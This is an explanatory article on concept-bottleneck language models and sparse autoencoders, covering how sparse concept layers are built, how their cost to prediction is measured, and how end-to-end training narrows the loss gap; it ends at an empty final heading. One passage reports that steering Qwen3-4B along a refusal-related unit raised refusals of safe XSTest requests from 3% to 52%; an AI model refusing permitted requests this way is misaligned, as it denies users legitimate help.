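# Concept-bottleneck language models: how a sparse concept layer is built into a transformer and what it costs in performance

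## What a concept layer does and how its cost is measured

A concept-bottleneck language model is a language model with an extra layer whose units are each meant to represent something a person can recognise, such as a topic, a tone, a grammatical role or a property of a molecule. Only a few units are active at a time, and the layer passes on what those units can express. Researchers build such layers so that people can see which concepts were active when the model produced a word, and can turn a concept up or down to see how the output changes. However, the layer may discard information the model needs. The main open questions are how large this loss is and whether a small loss means that the model's predictions really depend on the concepts.

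An ordinary language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the architecture behind most current models, turns each token into a vector and sends it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to the vector. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value for one token position after a given layer is the *hidden state* $h$. The additions come from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The *output head*, at the top of the stack, is a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary entry. The score of token $y$, its *logit*, is the dot product $W_y \cdot h$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The *cross-entropy loss* is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually come next,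 in nats if the logarithm is natural. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that loss, so a perplexity of 12 corresponds to an even guess among 12 tokens.

### The original concept bottleneck

The idea comes from image classification. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took an ordinary image network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept on a list, and added a loss that trained each unit to match its concept. The network then has the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image to concept values and $f$ maps those values to a label, so the label depends on the image only through the concept values. They trained such networks to grade knee osteoarthritis on a four-level scale from x-rays, using 10 clinical findings as concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They also trained them to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to, using 112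 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

They trained the two halves in three ways. The independent scheme trains $f$ on the true concepts, so $f$ receives $g$'s imperfect predictions only at test time. The sequential scheme trains $g$ first and then fits $f$ to its predictions. The joint scheme trains both at once on the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. It approaches an ordinary classifier as $\lambda$ falls to zero and the sequential scheme as $\lambda$ grows.

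On the x-rays, the joint and sequential versions had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, lower than the standard network's 0.441. But on the birds, the standard network did best, getting 17.5% of test photographs wrong, compared with 19.9% for the joint version and about 24% for the other two. The increase in error was smaller in the joint version, where the label loss could reshape the concept units, but that reshaping may cause *leakage*, where a unit carries information that its label does not describe. The bottleneck also lets a radiologist change the grade by overruling "bone spur". When Koh and colleagues corrected wrong concept values at test time, accuracy rose well above the standard network's.

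### The layer and its sparsity rule

In a language model the concept layer takes in a hidden state and gives one back:

$$z = \mathrm{sparsify}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad h' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b'.$$

The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ scores $h$ against each of $M$ concept units, and the sparsify step sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder then adds up one direction for each unit with a nonzero score, weighted by the unit's activation, so that $h' = b' + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The difference $h - h'$ is the *error term*. Some systems drop it, while others add it back, which restores $h$ exactly, so the layer does not affect the model's performance regardless of what its units contain.

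Koh's bottleneck was narrow because it had few units. Here $M$ is often many times the length of $h$, and the narrowness comes from how few units are active per token on average, a number known as L0. When nobody has assigned labels to the units and the layer's only task is to rebuild $h$, it is a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. Its usual objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - h'\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

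a reconstruction loss plus a penalty on activity. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, raising $\lambda$ switches more units off and loses information, while lowering it gives a faithful copy that leans on too many units to read.

The older way to get sparsity combines ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and a penalty equal to the sum of the activations, the L1 norm. L0 changes in whole steps and so gives training no useful gradient, whereas L1 falls smoothly. But L1 also increases with the strength of each active unit, so it pushes activations below the values that would best reconstruct the input, an effect called *shrinkage*. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single unit that should reproduce the value 1. With $\lambda = 1$, training minimises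 $(1-z)^2 + z$, which gives $z = 1/2$ even though $z = 1$ would be a perfect copy. The layer can also lower the L1 penalty without switching anything off, by scaling its activations down and its decoder directions up, so developers usually hold each direction at length one.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest scores and zeroes the rest, which sets L0 directly and leaves reconstruction as the main training loss. The rule also removes shrinkage, but it gives every token the same $k$, whether the token is a comma or a surname.

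JumpReLU gives each unit its own threshold $\theta$. Scores above $\theta$ pass through unchanged and scores below it become zero, so the number of active units can vary from token to token. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combine this rule with a penalty on L0 itself. The threshold is hard to train because, for almost any single token, a slight change in $\theta$ has no effect, so the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero. But the average loss over many tokens does change, and they estimate that change from scores within a small window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, their layers rebuilt hidden states at least as faithfully as TopK layers with the same L0.

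### Position and training

The layer can sit in the middle of the network or at its end. Gao and colleagues placed theirs five-sixths of the way up GPT-4, where they expected hidden states to hold many features without yet being specialised for the next token. The layers above still transform $h'$ in nonlinear ways, and attention at later positions draws on it as well, so a researcher who wants to know what a unit does to the output has to switch it off and look. If the layer sits just before the output head, only a matrix multiplication remains, and each logit splits exactly into contributions from the units:

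$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot b' + \sum_i z_i\,(W_y \cdot d_i).$$

The company Guide Labs chose this position for its model Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). A milder option is to place the layer on a branch, where it rebuilds only what one MLP or attention block adds to the residual stream. The rest of the stream bypasses the layer unchanged.

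Developers obtain the layer in three ways. They can freeze a trained language model and fit the layer to its recorded hidden states, usually without next-token prediction in the objective. They can fine-tune the model with the layer in place and cross-entropy as part of the loss, so that the later weights adapt to the layer's output. Or they can train the model and layer together from scratch, as Guide Labs did; if the training text carries concept labels, the result resembles Koh's joint scheme. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a design intrinsically interpretable when its concept units lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. An SAE fitted to recorded hidden states does not affect the model's output until someone inserts $h'$ into the forward pass, so its effect on performance can be measured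 only then.

The right baseline also depends on how the layer is built in. If the original model is frozen, it can be compared with and without the layer. If the model is fine-tuned, a fair baseline is the same model given the same extra training without the layer, because that training alone may lower the loss. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version, so researchers must either train a matching model without the layer or settle for a comparison with other people's models. Shani (2026) maps these options in the position paper *From Found to Designed* and finds no benchmark that compares designs across them.

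### A worked example

In a small example, the hidden state is $h = (3, 1)$ and three units have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with zero biases. Each unit's score is the dot product of its direction with $h$, so the scores are 3, 1 and 2.6. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the first unit, and the layer returns $h' = (3, 0)$. JumpReLU with every threshold at 2.8 would do the same. The error term is $(0, 1)$ and the reconstruction loss is 1.

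Now give the model a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, with output rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Without the layer the logits are $(3, 2)$; with it they are $(3, 0)$. The probability of A goes from 0.73 to 0.95 and that of B from 0.27 to 0.05. The *KL divergence* between the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

is about 0.27 nats. If the old probabilities are correct, so that B really does follow 27% of the time, the expected loss rises by exactly this amount, from 0.582 to 0.855 nats, and the perplexity computed from it rises by a factor of about 1.31.

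The concept layer can lower or raise the loss on a single token. The loss falls from 0.31 to 0.05 if the next token is A, but rises from 1.31 to 3.05 if it is B.

When the layer keeps a second unit ($k = 2$), the scores are 3 and 2.6. Their directions overlap, so the sum overshoots to $(4.56, 2.08)$ and the reconstruction loss grows from 1 to 3.6. But the logits are now 4.56 and 4.16, which gives A a probability of 0.60, and the KL divergence drops to 0.04. The rebuilt state is further from the original while the prediction is closer, because squared distance weights all directions equally and the output head is more sensitive to some than others. Reconstruction loss and KL divergence can also diverge in real models. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error tracked KL divergence and loss closely across autoencoders of different sizes at a fixed sparsity, but that this relation could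 fail when they changed $k$ after training. A low reconstruction loss is therefore weak evidence that the layer has little effect on the model's predictions, and most researchers measure the effect on the output as well.

### Measures of cost

The simplest measure is the *loss gap*, the cross-entropy with the layer in place minus that of the unmodified model. *Jumping Ahead* uses it as its main measure and calls it "delta LM loss". Its exponential is the perplexity ratio, so a gap of 0.1 nats means a perplexity about 10.5% higher. Both are averages, so they can hide heavy damage on rare tokens when most tokens are easy to predict. Both also depend on the test text. In Gemma-7B, an earlier Google model, gated SAEs on one attention site *lowered* the loss, in one case from 2.543 to 2.512 nats. This happened because the text differed from Gemma's own pretraining mix, and at that site even replacing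 the activations with their mean lowered the loss. The gap is also hard to interpret without L0, since rebuilding $h$ becomes trivial as the number of active units approaches the length of $h$.

KL divergence compares the two models' whole next-token distributions, without using the token that actually came next. It therefore detects changes that cancel out in the average loss. When used as a measure of damage, it also includes changes that improve the prediction, because any difference from the unmodified model makes it greater than zero.

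Many SAE papers report a percentage instead, the *share of loss recovered*. With $H$ for the unmodified model's loss, $H'$ for the loss with the layer, and $H_0$ for the loss when zeros replace the layer's output, it is

$$1 - \frac{H' - H}{H_0 - H}.$$

A perfect copy scores 100% and a layer that outputs nothing scores 0%. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) presents a KL score built the same way. The problem with this kind of score is its denominator. The figures below are from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' measurements of gated SAEs, which are related to JumpReLU SAEs. Each has 131,072 units and is placed at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, whose unmodified loss is 2.543 nats.

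| What the SAE rebuilds | L0 | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered | Loss gap | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 31.8 | 2.648 | 30.359 | 99.62% | 0.106 | 1.11 |
| MLP output | 36.0 | 2.553 | 2.588 | 76.36% | 0.011 | 1.01 |
| Attention output | 28.1 | 2.548 | 2.557 | 63.78% | 0.005 | 1.01 |

The residual-stream SAE has by far the best percentage but also does by far the most harm, about ten times as much as the SAE on the MLP output. An even guess over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5 nats, and zeroing the residual stream gives more than twice that, so almost any SAE looks good against this baseline. Zeroing a single MLP hardly changes the loss, which leaves little to recover. In the two-token example, the formula gives about −146% because zeroing $h$ leaves an even guess, which has a lower loss than the layer's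 output, where too much probability is on A.

Gao and colleagues objected to the percentage for this reason and proposed instead to report how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million units, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the zeroing formula, but the spliced model's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The compute measure is more informative than the percentage, but it requires a curve of loss against compute for the same family of models, which few people outside the developer have. Loss also falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest gap in nats corresponds to a large fraction of compute. And two models with equal average loss need not be good at the same things.

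*Benchmark accuracy* is closer to what users care about, but it can miss changes in the model's probabilities. In the worked example, A stays the more probable token throughout, so a test that scores only the top answer shows no change. When there is no twin model without the layer, accuracy also mixes the layer's effect with every other difference between the models compared. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison can't separate how much of the shortfall comes from the concept layer and how much from using less compute, so they also trained matched families of models with and without the layer.

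The number of *added parameters* measures the layer's size, but excludes the compute used to train it and the work of labelling text with concepts. A layer with $M$ units on hidden states of length $d$ adds about $2Md$ weights, so 131,072 units on states of length 4,096 add about 1.07 billion. The concept module in Steerling-8B accounts for 4% of the model's parameters.

None of these measures depends on whether a unit means anything. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, that an infinitely wide layer with one active unit per token could rebuild every hidden state perfectly by giving each its own unit, but would explain nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values did only modestly worse than trained ones on cross-entropy and KL divergence. A version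 whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random start matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. Conversely, in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, Matryoshka SAEs, which have nested sets of units, rebuilt hidden states slightly less well than other SAE designs but separated concepts much better.

Measures of performance loss are the most common in the literature partly because they are stable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared the spread in scores across four SAE designs with the variation in a single design's score between training checkpoints. The ratio of spread to variation was 10.4 for the KL measure and 8.4 for the cross-entropy measure. It was only 1.8 for automated interpretability scores, in which a language model tests whether a written description of a unit predicts when it is active. That is too low to identify the best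 design from one checkpoint.

### Why next-token prediction needs more than classification

Koh's concepts were nearly sufficient to predict the labels. Radiologists use the ten clinical findings when they assign the grade. For the birds, a majority vote gave every training photograph of a species the same attributes, so a correct attribute list nearly identifies the species. The model also predicts only one label per image, which carries at most 2 bits for a four-level grade and 7.6 bits for one of 200 species.

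A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens at every position, and its loss depends on the probability of the token that actually comes next. The bottleneck therefore has to roughly preserve the relative probabilities of the likely tokens, as well as which one ranks first, because the penalty for a token that the layer has all but ruled out has no upper limit. Token B was a small example, adding 1.74 nats to the loss each time it occurred. The next token also often depends on details that a person would not list as concepts, such as the spelling of a surname from two pages back, the third digit of a price, or whether a bracket is still open. A unit for "contract law" makes some tokens more likely but does not supply any of these details. If the layer is in the middle of the network, its omissions also affect later positions, because attention there uses the rebuilt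 states.

Steerling's developers assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts but did not rely on named concepts alone. Madsen and colleagues trace this approach to earlier generative models that paired the supervised concepts with a *free channel*, a set of unlabelled units for information the named concepts don't cover. Those models also used a loss that pushed the unlabelled directions to be orthogonal to the named ones, to discourage the free channel from duplicating the named concepts.

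## Sparse autoencoders placed inside a frozen model

The simplest way to give a language model a concept layer is to leave the model's weights unchanged and fit an SAE to the hidden states it already produces. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs trained this way on Google's Gemma 2 models. They cover every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter version.

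Gemma Scope ran text through the model and recorded the vector at the chosen layer for each token, leaving out the markers for the start and end of a document. The vectors for eight billion tokens at one site in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes. Gemma Scope then rescaled the vectors so that their average squared length was one. Raw lengths differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so without this step the same sparsity weight $\lambda$ would have a much stronger effect at some layers than at others. It trained each SAE, a JumpReLU layer with an L0 penalty, on 4 to 16 billion of these vectors while keeping Gemma's weights fixed.

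The loss gap was the average difference in loss between two runs of the model on the same held-out text, which consisted of 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The first run was normal, and in the second the layers above the SAE received $h'$ instead of $h$.

### Two early measurements

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked on a much smaller scale, with SAEs that took less than an hour to train on a single GPU. They used ReLU and an L1 penalty, and the decoder matrix was the transpose of the encoder matrix. They mainly studied whether the units were easier to interpret than individual neurons. To check what the SAE left out, they also replaced the hidden states at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a six-layer open model with hidden states of length 512, with the SAE's reconstructions. Perplexity on the Pile, a large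 public text collection, rose from 25 to 40, a loss gap of $\ln(40/25) \approx 0.47$ nats. They give this figure without the SAE's width (number of units) or L0. Their residual-stream SAEs had between half and eight times as many units as the hidden state has coordinates, which would be 256 to 4,096 units here.

A year later, Gao and colleagues inserted the 16-million-unit TopK autoencoder into GPT-4, leaving it with the loss of a model trained on 10% of its compute. The increase in loss may still have been smaller than the one Cunningham and colleagues measured for Pythia. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 nats, for example, an SAE that raises the loss by only 0.2 nats, less than half the increase for Pythia, leaves the model equivalent to one trained on 10% of the compute. Longer training would probably have reduced the damage, since Gao and colleagues ran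 out of compute after 40 billion tokens, before this SAE had converged.

### The released suites

Developers now release SAEs in large sets so that other researchers don't have to train their own. Training *Gemma Scope* took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. In December 2025 Google followed it with *Gemma Scope 2*, for the Gemma 3 models. This set also includes *transcoders*, which predict an MLP's output from its input, so that inserting one replaces the MLP's computation. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the chat-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models.

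| Suite | Sites | Units per SAE | Active units per token | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Residual stream, MLP, attention | 16,000 to 1 million | Several settings per site | JumpReLU |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Residual stream, MLP, attention | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | JumpReLU |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | TopK |
| He and colleagues | Residual stream, MLP, attention | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 | JumpReLU |

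Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one of the Gemma 3 sets, recommends 64,000 or 256,000 units for most purposes, with 30 to 60 active.

The loss increase from these newer SAEs is harder to quantify. He et al. chart their loss gaps by layer without stating the values, and *Qwen-Scope* presents its SAEs mainly through applications such as steering and filtering data. The gap of 0.106 nats on Gemma-7B's residual stream, with about 32 units active, is still a useful guide to scale. Several of the newer SAEs keep two to five times as many units active, which should lower the gap, but the models and test texts differ too much to calculate how far it has fallen.

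### What changes the size of the gap

The most direct way to shrink the gap is to let more units be active. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with no point at which accuracy suddenly improved, so the data do not single out a correct number of active units. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 autoencoders for the share of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained after training to convergence. With $M$ units, of which $k$ are active, it is

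$$U(M,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln M - 0.042\ln k\,\ln M} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The second term does not contain $M$, so it is a floor that no amount of width removes. The formula gives these values:

| Active units | 131,072 units | 16.8 million units | Unlimited units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Increasing the number of active units from 32 to 128 lowers the unexplained share by about a fifth, while making the SAE 128 times wider lowers it by a little under a third. The last column is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues had not expected the unexplained share to have a floor, since an arbitrarily large autoencoder can in principle copy its input. They suggest that hidden states may contain some noise with no structure for the units to learn.

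More active units also give a person more to read at every token. Gao and colleagues found that when the number of active units approached the length of the hidden state (512 against 768 in GPT-2 small), SAEs learned many units that were active on a large share of tokens and were noticeably harder to interpret. The formula holds only when $k$ is well below the length of the hidden state.

Width helps partly because a wider SAE can pass on more information, whether or not it has found better concepts. The SAE passes on which units are active as well as how strongly, and a larger dictionary offers more combinations. Choosing 32 units out of 131,072 can convey up to about 426 bits, and choosing 32 out of 16.8 million up to about 650, compared with the 7.6 bits needed to name one of 200 bird species. Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare reconstruction error across widths, because the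 wider SAE is a looser bottleneck. On Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000 to 524,000 units and found that wider ones had smaller loss gaps at the same L0. They also warn that some of the extra units may be narrower versions of old ones, or combinations that often occur together, so the smaller gap need not mean that the SAE has found new concepts. On attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, however, He and colleagues found that SAEs with 65,000 units recovered performance less consistently from layer to layer than those with 16,000.

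Studies agree less about how the harm to predictions varies by layer. In GPT-2 small, using an SAE with 32,768 units and 32 active, Gao and colleagues found that the harm grew steadily from the first layer to the last. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found little harm in the first two layers, a sharp increase over the next few, and then a gradual improvement towards the top. They suggest that the early layers hold simple local features and that the layers with more harm mix features more heavily, but they did not test this. The two groups used different sparsity rules and numbers of active units, so the disagreement may come from the SAEs as much as from the models. Anyone inserting an SAE therefore has to measure the harm at the layer they use.

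Lieberum and colleagues consistently found the largest gaps on the residual stream, although the share of variance left unexplained was similar at all three sites. Their explanation is that the residual stream carries everything from the earlier layers, while one MLP or attention block contributes a small fraction of it, so even a large relative error in the block's output is a small error in the sum. For attention, He and colleagues report the opposite, with the worst recovery of the three sites in both models they tested. The disagreement may come from how they measured recovery. They call their measure the change in loss but describe it as the extent to which the model's original performance can be recovered. If that means a percentage of loss recovered, attention could have the worst recovery and still have the smallest gap in nats, as it did on Gemma-7B.

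Gao and colleagues found that, among models of the GPT-4 family, an SAE on a larger model needed more units to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active units was held fixed, and adding units reduced the error more slowly. This suggests that an SAE design that lowers a small model's performance by a tolerable amount will lower a large model's performance more, unless the developer makes the SAE wider or less sparse. However, this evidence is about squared error, and nobody in these studies varied model size alone while measuring the loss gap.

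The gap also depends on the test text. Across parts of the Pile, the *Gemma Scope* SAEs had their smallest gaps on formulaic mathematics problems and their largest on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The SAEs were trained mostly on English, so an average gap on English web text may understate the performance loss in a language such as Finnish.

### Why a small squared error can do large damage

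In the two-token example, a small error in the wrong direction distorted the prediction, but a large error can be harmless. If the reconstruction of $(3, 1)$ were $(5, 2)$, the squared error would be 5, against 1 for $(3, 0)$. Yet the logits would go from 3 and 2 to 5 and 4, and the probabilities would not change, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits.

For small errors there is a general formula. If $e$ is the error term, the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the layer is approximately

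$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} F e,$$

where the matrix $F$, known as the Fisher information, records how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small movement of $h$ in each direction. There is no first-order term because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at $e = 0$. SAE training minimises $e^{\top} e$, which amounts to treating every direction as equally important to the output.

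An SAE with only a few active units has to drop some directions, and dropping a direction adds squared error equal to the variance along it. Suppose one direction holds 10% of the variance and has a sensitivity of 0.01, while another holds 1% and has a sensitivity of 1. Training favours keeping the first, because dropping it would add ten times as much squared error. But dropping the second would harm the predictions ten times as much, because that harm depends on variance multiplied by sensitivity.

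At most layers of GPT-2 small, the hidden-state vector of a sequence's first token is more than ten times as long as those at other positions. Gao and colleagues found that their SAEs reconstructed these vectors very accurately relative to their size, but substituting the reconstructions still harmed predictions more than at other positions. This is probably because attention heads at later positions attend to the first token when they have nothing to fetch, so a small error there disturbs many later predictions. The *Qwen-Scope* developers filtered very long hidden-state vectors out of their training data to keep the reconstruction objective stable, and found that in two of the Qwen3 models these most often came from the first token. Anyone inserting those SAEs therefore needs a separate rule for the first token.

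The mismatch also appears on ordinary tokens. When He and colleagues doubled the number of active units from 80 to 160, the variance explained barely changed but the model's predictions generally improved, so the added units carried little variance but held information that the model used. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to its chat-tuned version. These SAEs did almost as well on the loss gap as SAEs trained on the chat model, but explained less variance. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training adds some features that take up variance but have little effect on the next token. In Gao and colleagues' comparison of sparsity rules at equal L0, TopK SAEs harmed predictions less than other kinds of SAE with the same squared error.

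Cunningham and colleagues proposed training the SAE to preserve the model's outputs instead of its hidden states. Researchers have since tried this, and have also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, to adapt the model to the SAE. Both methods depart from the simple recipe, which trains the SAE without using the model's output.

### Adding the error term back

Researchers who want to study a model's units without damaging its predictions can add the error term back at each token, which closes the loss gap. The units become useful when someone changes one of them. Setting unit $i$ from $z_i$ to a new value $z_i^{*}$ gives

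$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h + (z_i^{*} - z_i)\,d_i,$$

so the edit moves the hidden state along one decoder direction and leaves everything else in place, including whatever the SAE failed to rebuild.

Cunningham and colleagues used this kind of edit to find the units behind a particular prediction. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is Bob, and altered versions with another name in Bob's place. In the run on the original sentence, they set selected units to their values from the altered version, then measured the KL divergence between the resulting output and the output for the altered sentence. They needed fewer edits to reach a given divergence with their SAE than with principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the hidden states.

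The same experiment shows what the error term keeps out of reach. If they change every unit, the hidden state becomes

$$h_{\mathrm{orig}} + (h'_{\mathrm{alt}} - h'_{\mathrm{orig}}) = h'_{\mathrm{alt}} + e_{\mathrm{orig}},$$

which is the reconstruction for the altered sentence plus the error term from the original one. Any information about Bob in that error term survives all the edits. Cunningham and colleagues found that the sparser SAEs, which rebuilt hidden states less accurately, stopped further from the target output even when many units had changed.

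Steering in the recent suites also uses the original hidden state. *Qwen-Scope* strengthens a concept by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to $h$, so the reconstruction never enters the forward pass. He et al. did the same with a unit associated with refusals. In Qwen3-4B, steering raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a test set for excessive refusal, from 69% to 95% for unsafe requests and from 3% to 52% for safe ones. The steering itself caused this loss of usefulness, which would not appear in the SAE's loss gap. An SAE with a large loss gap can still supply a useful direction for steering.

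A layer with the error term added back is no longer a bottleneck, because whatever the units miss still reaches the layers above. The error term may contain features as well as noise, since Lieberum and colleagues point out that wider SAEs pick up features that narrower ones miss. If the layer sits just before the output head, the error term $e$ adds $W_y \cdot e$ to the logit of token $y$, in addition to the units' contributions.

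In the two-token example with one active unit, the error term is $(0, 1)$. The unit supplies A's entire logit of 3, and the error term supplies B's entire logit of 2. Adding the error term back restores B's original probability of 27%, but no unit describes the part of the hidden state that produces B's logit.

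## Retraining the autoencoder or the model to reduce the loss gap

Part of the loss gap arises because squared error favours directions with high variance over those that matter to the output. The remedies researchers have tried all use the KL divergence of the model's output as a training loss. They can train the SAE on this loss from the start, add it briefly at the end of ordinary training, or keep the SAE fixed and retrain the language model to work with it.

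### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the reconstruction loss altogether. At each training step they insert $h'$ into the frozen model, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with that of the unmodified model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

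The gradient travels back through the frozen layers and changes only the SAE.

In the two-token example, end-to-end training could remove the error in the probabilities, but it would change what the active unit measures. With one active unit, the SAE returned $(3, 0)$ for $(3, 1)$ and gave token A too much probability. If training made the unit return $(1, 0)$ instead, the logits would be 1 and 0, which give the same probabilities as the original logits, 3 and 2. The KL divergence would fall from 0.27 to zero, while the squared error would rise from 1 to 5. To do this for every hidden state that gives A the higher probability, the encoder would have to compute $h_1 - 2h_2$, the logit for A minus the logit for B. The unit would then measure this difference instead of the first coordinate.

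In a real model, several layers lie between the SAE and the output, and Braun and colleagues worried that the rebuilt state might reach the right prediction by a different route through them. They therefore trained a second version that also has to keep the later hidden states close to the originals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{h}^{(k)} - h^{(k)}\|^2 .$$

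Here $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\hat{h}^{(k)}$ is the hidden state at layer $k$ when the SAE is in place. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the SAE can still discard anything in its input that the next layers don't use.

They tested both versions on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 46,080 ReLU units each, trained on about 400 million tokens. The table gives the loss gap in nats for SAEs with similar sparsity, with L0 in brackets.

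| Layer | Reconstruction loss | KL only | KL and later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

KL training cut the loss gap by 57% at layers 2 and 6 and by 35% at layer 10, where the SAE also had fewer active units. At layer 6, the ordinary SAE needed 69 active units to reach a gap that the KL-only version reached with about 28. Giving the ordinary SAEs more units or twice as much training text did not noticeably help, so extra training alone does not explain the difference.

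The worry about a different route was justified, because the KL-only SAEs rebuilt the later hidden states much less accurately than the ordinary ones, although their effect on the output was similar. Two KL-only SAEs trained from different random starts also learned quite different units, which suggests that many sets of units can preserve the same predictions. The version with the extra loss term had errors in the later layers close to those of the ordinary SAE, and its units were consistent between random starts. In automated tests at similar L0, its units were as interpretable as the ordinary SAE's. It lost little of the reduction in the loss gap, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants to know how the original model computes its answer.

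### A short fine-tune at the end

End-to-end training took Braun and colleagues 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, and the difference can be much larger when training several SAEs. Ordinary training can stop the language model at the chosen layer, record the hidden states once, shuffle them and reuse them for many SAEs. End-to-end training has to run the whole model, forwards and backwards, for each SAE. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, end-to-end training can use up to 48 times as much compute to run the language model.

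His alternative is to train on reconstruction loss as usual and switch to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|h-h'\|^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|h-h'\|^2}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

The factor $\alpha$, which he recalculates for every batch, makes the two terms equal in size. Without it, one term would dominate, since he found that their ratio ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model and layer. It also keeps the total loss at the size of the old reconstruction loss, so a sparsity penalty chosen for the first phase still has roughly the right strength in the second. Fine-tuning with KL alone reached almost the same validation loss but reconstructed the hidden states much less accurately.

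The fine-tune closed 20% to 50% of the loss gap. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 TopK units and 500 million tokens of training in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active units, in about half the time. At 20 active units it did worse and had not converged, so very sparse SAEs may need a longer fine-tune. At 160, ordinary training alone already matched or slightly beat end-to-end training. Karvonen's end-to-end runs used the mixed loss throughout and measured reconstruction at the SAE's own layer, so they don't exactly repeat either version that Braun and colleagues trained.

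*Gemma Scope 2* adopted the fine-tune for a select few of its SAEs and transcoders. Its loss adds a weight $\beta$ on the KL term, which lets the developer choose the balance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|h-h'\|^2 + \alpha\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{1+\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives Karvonen's version, and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training.

### Adapting the model to the SAE

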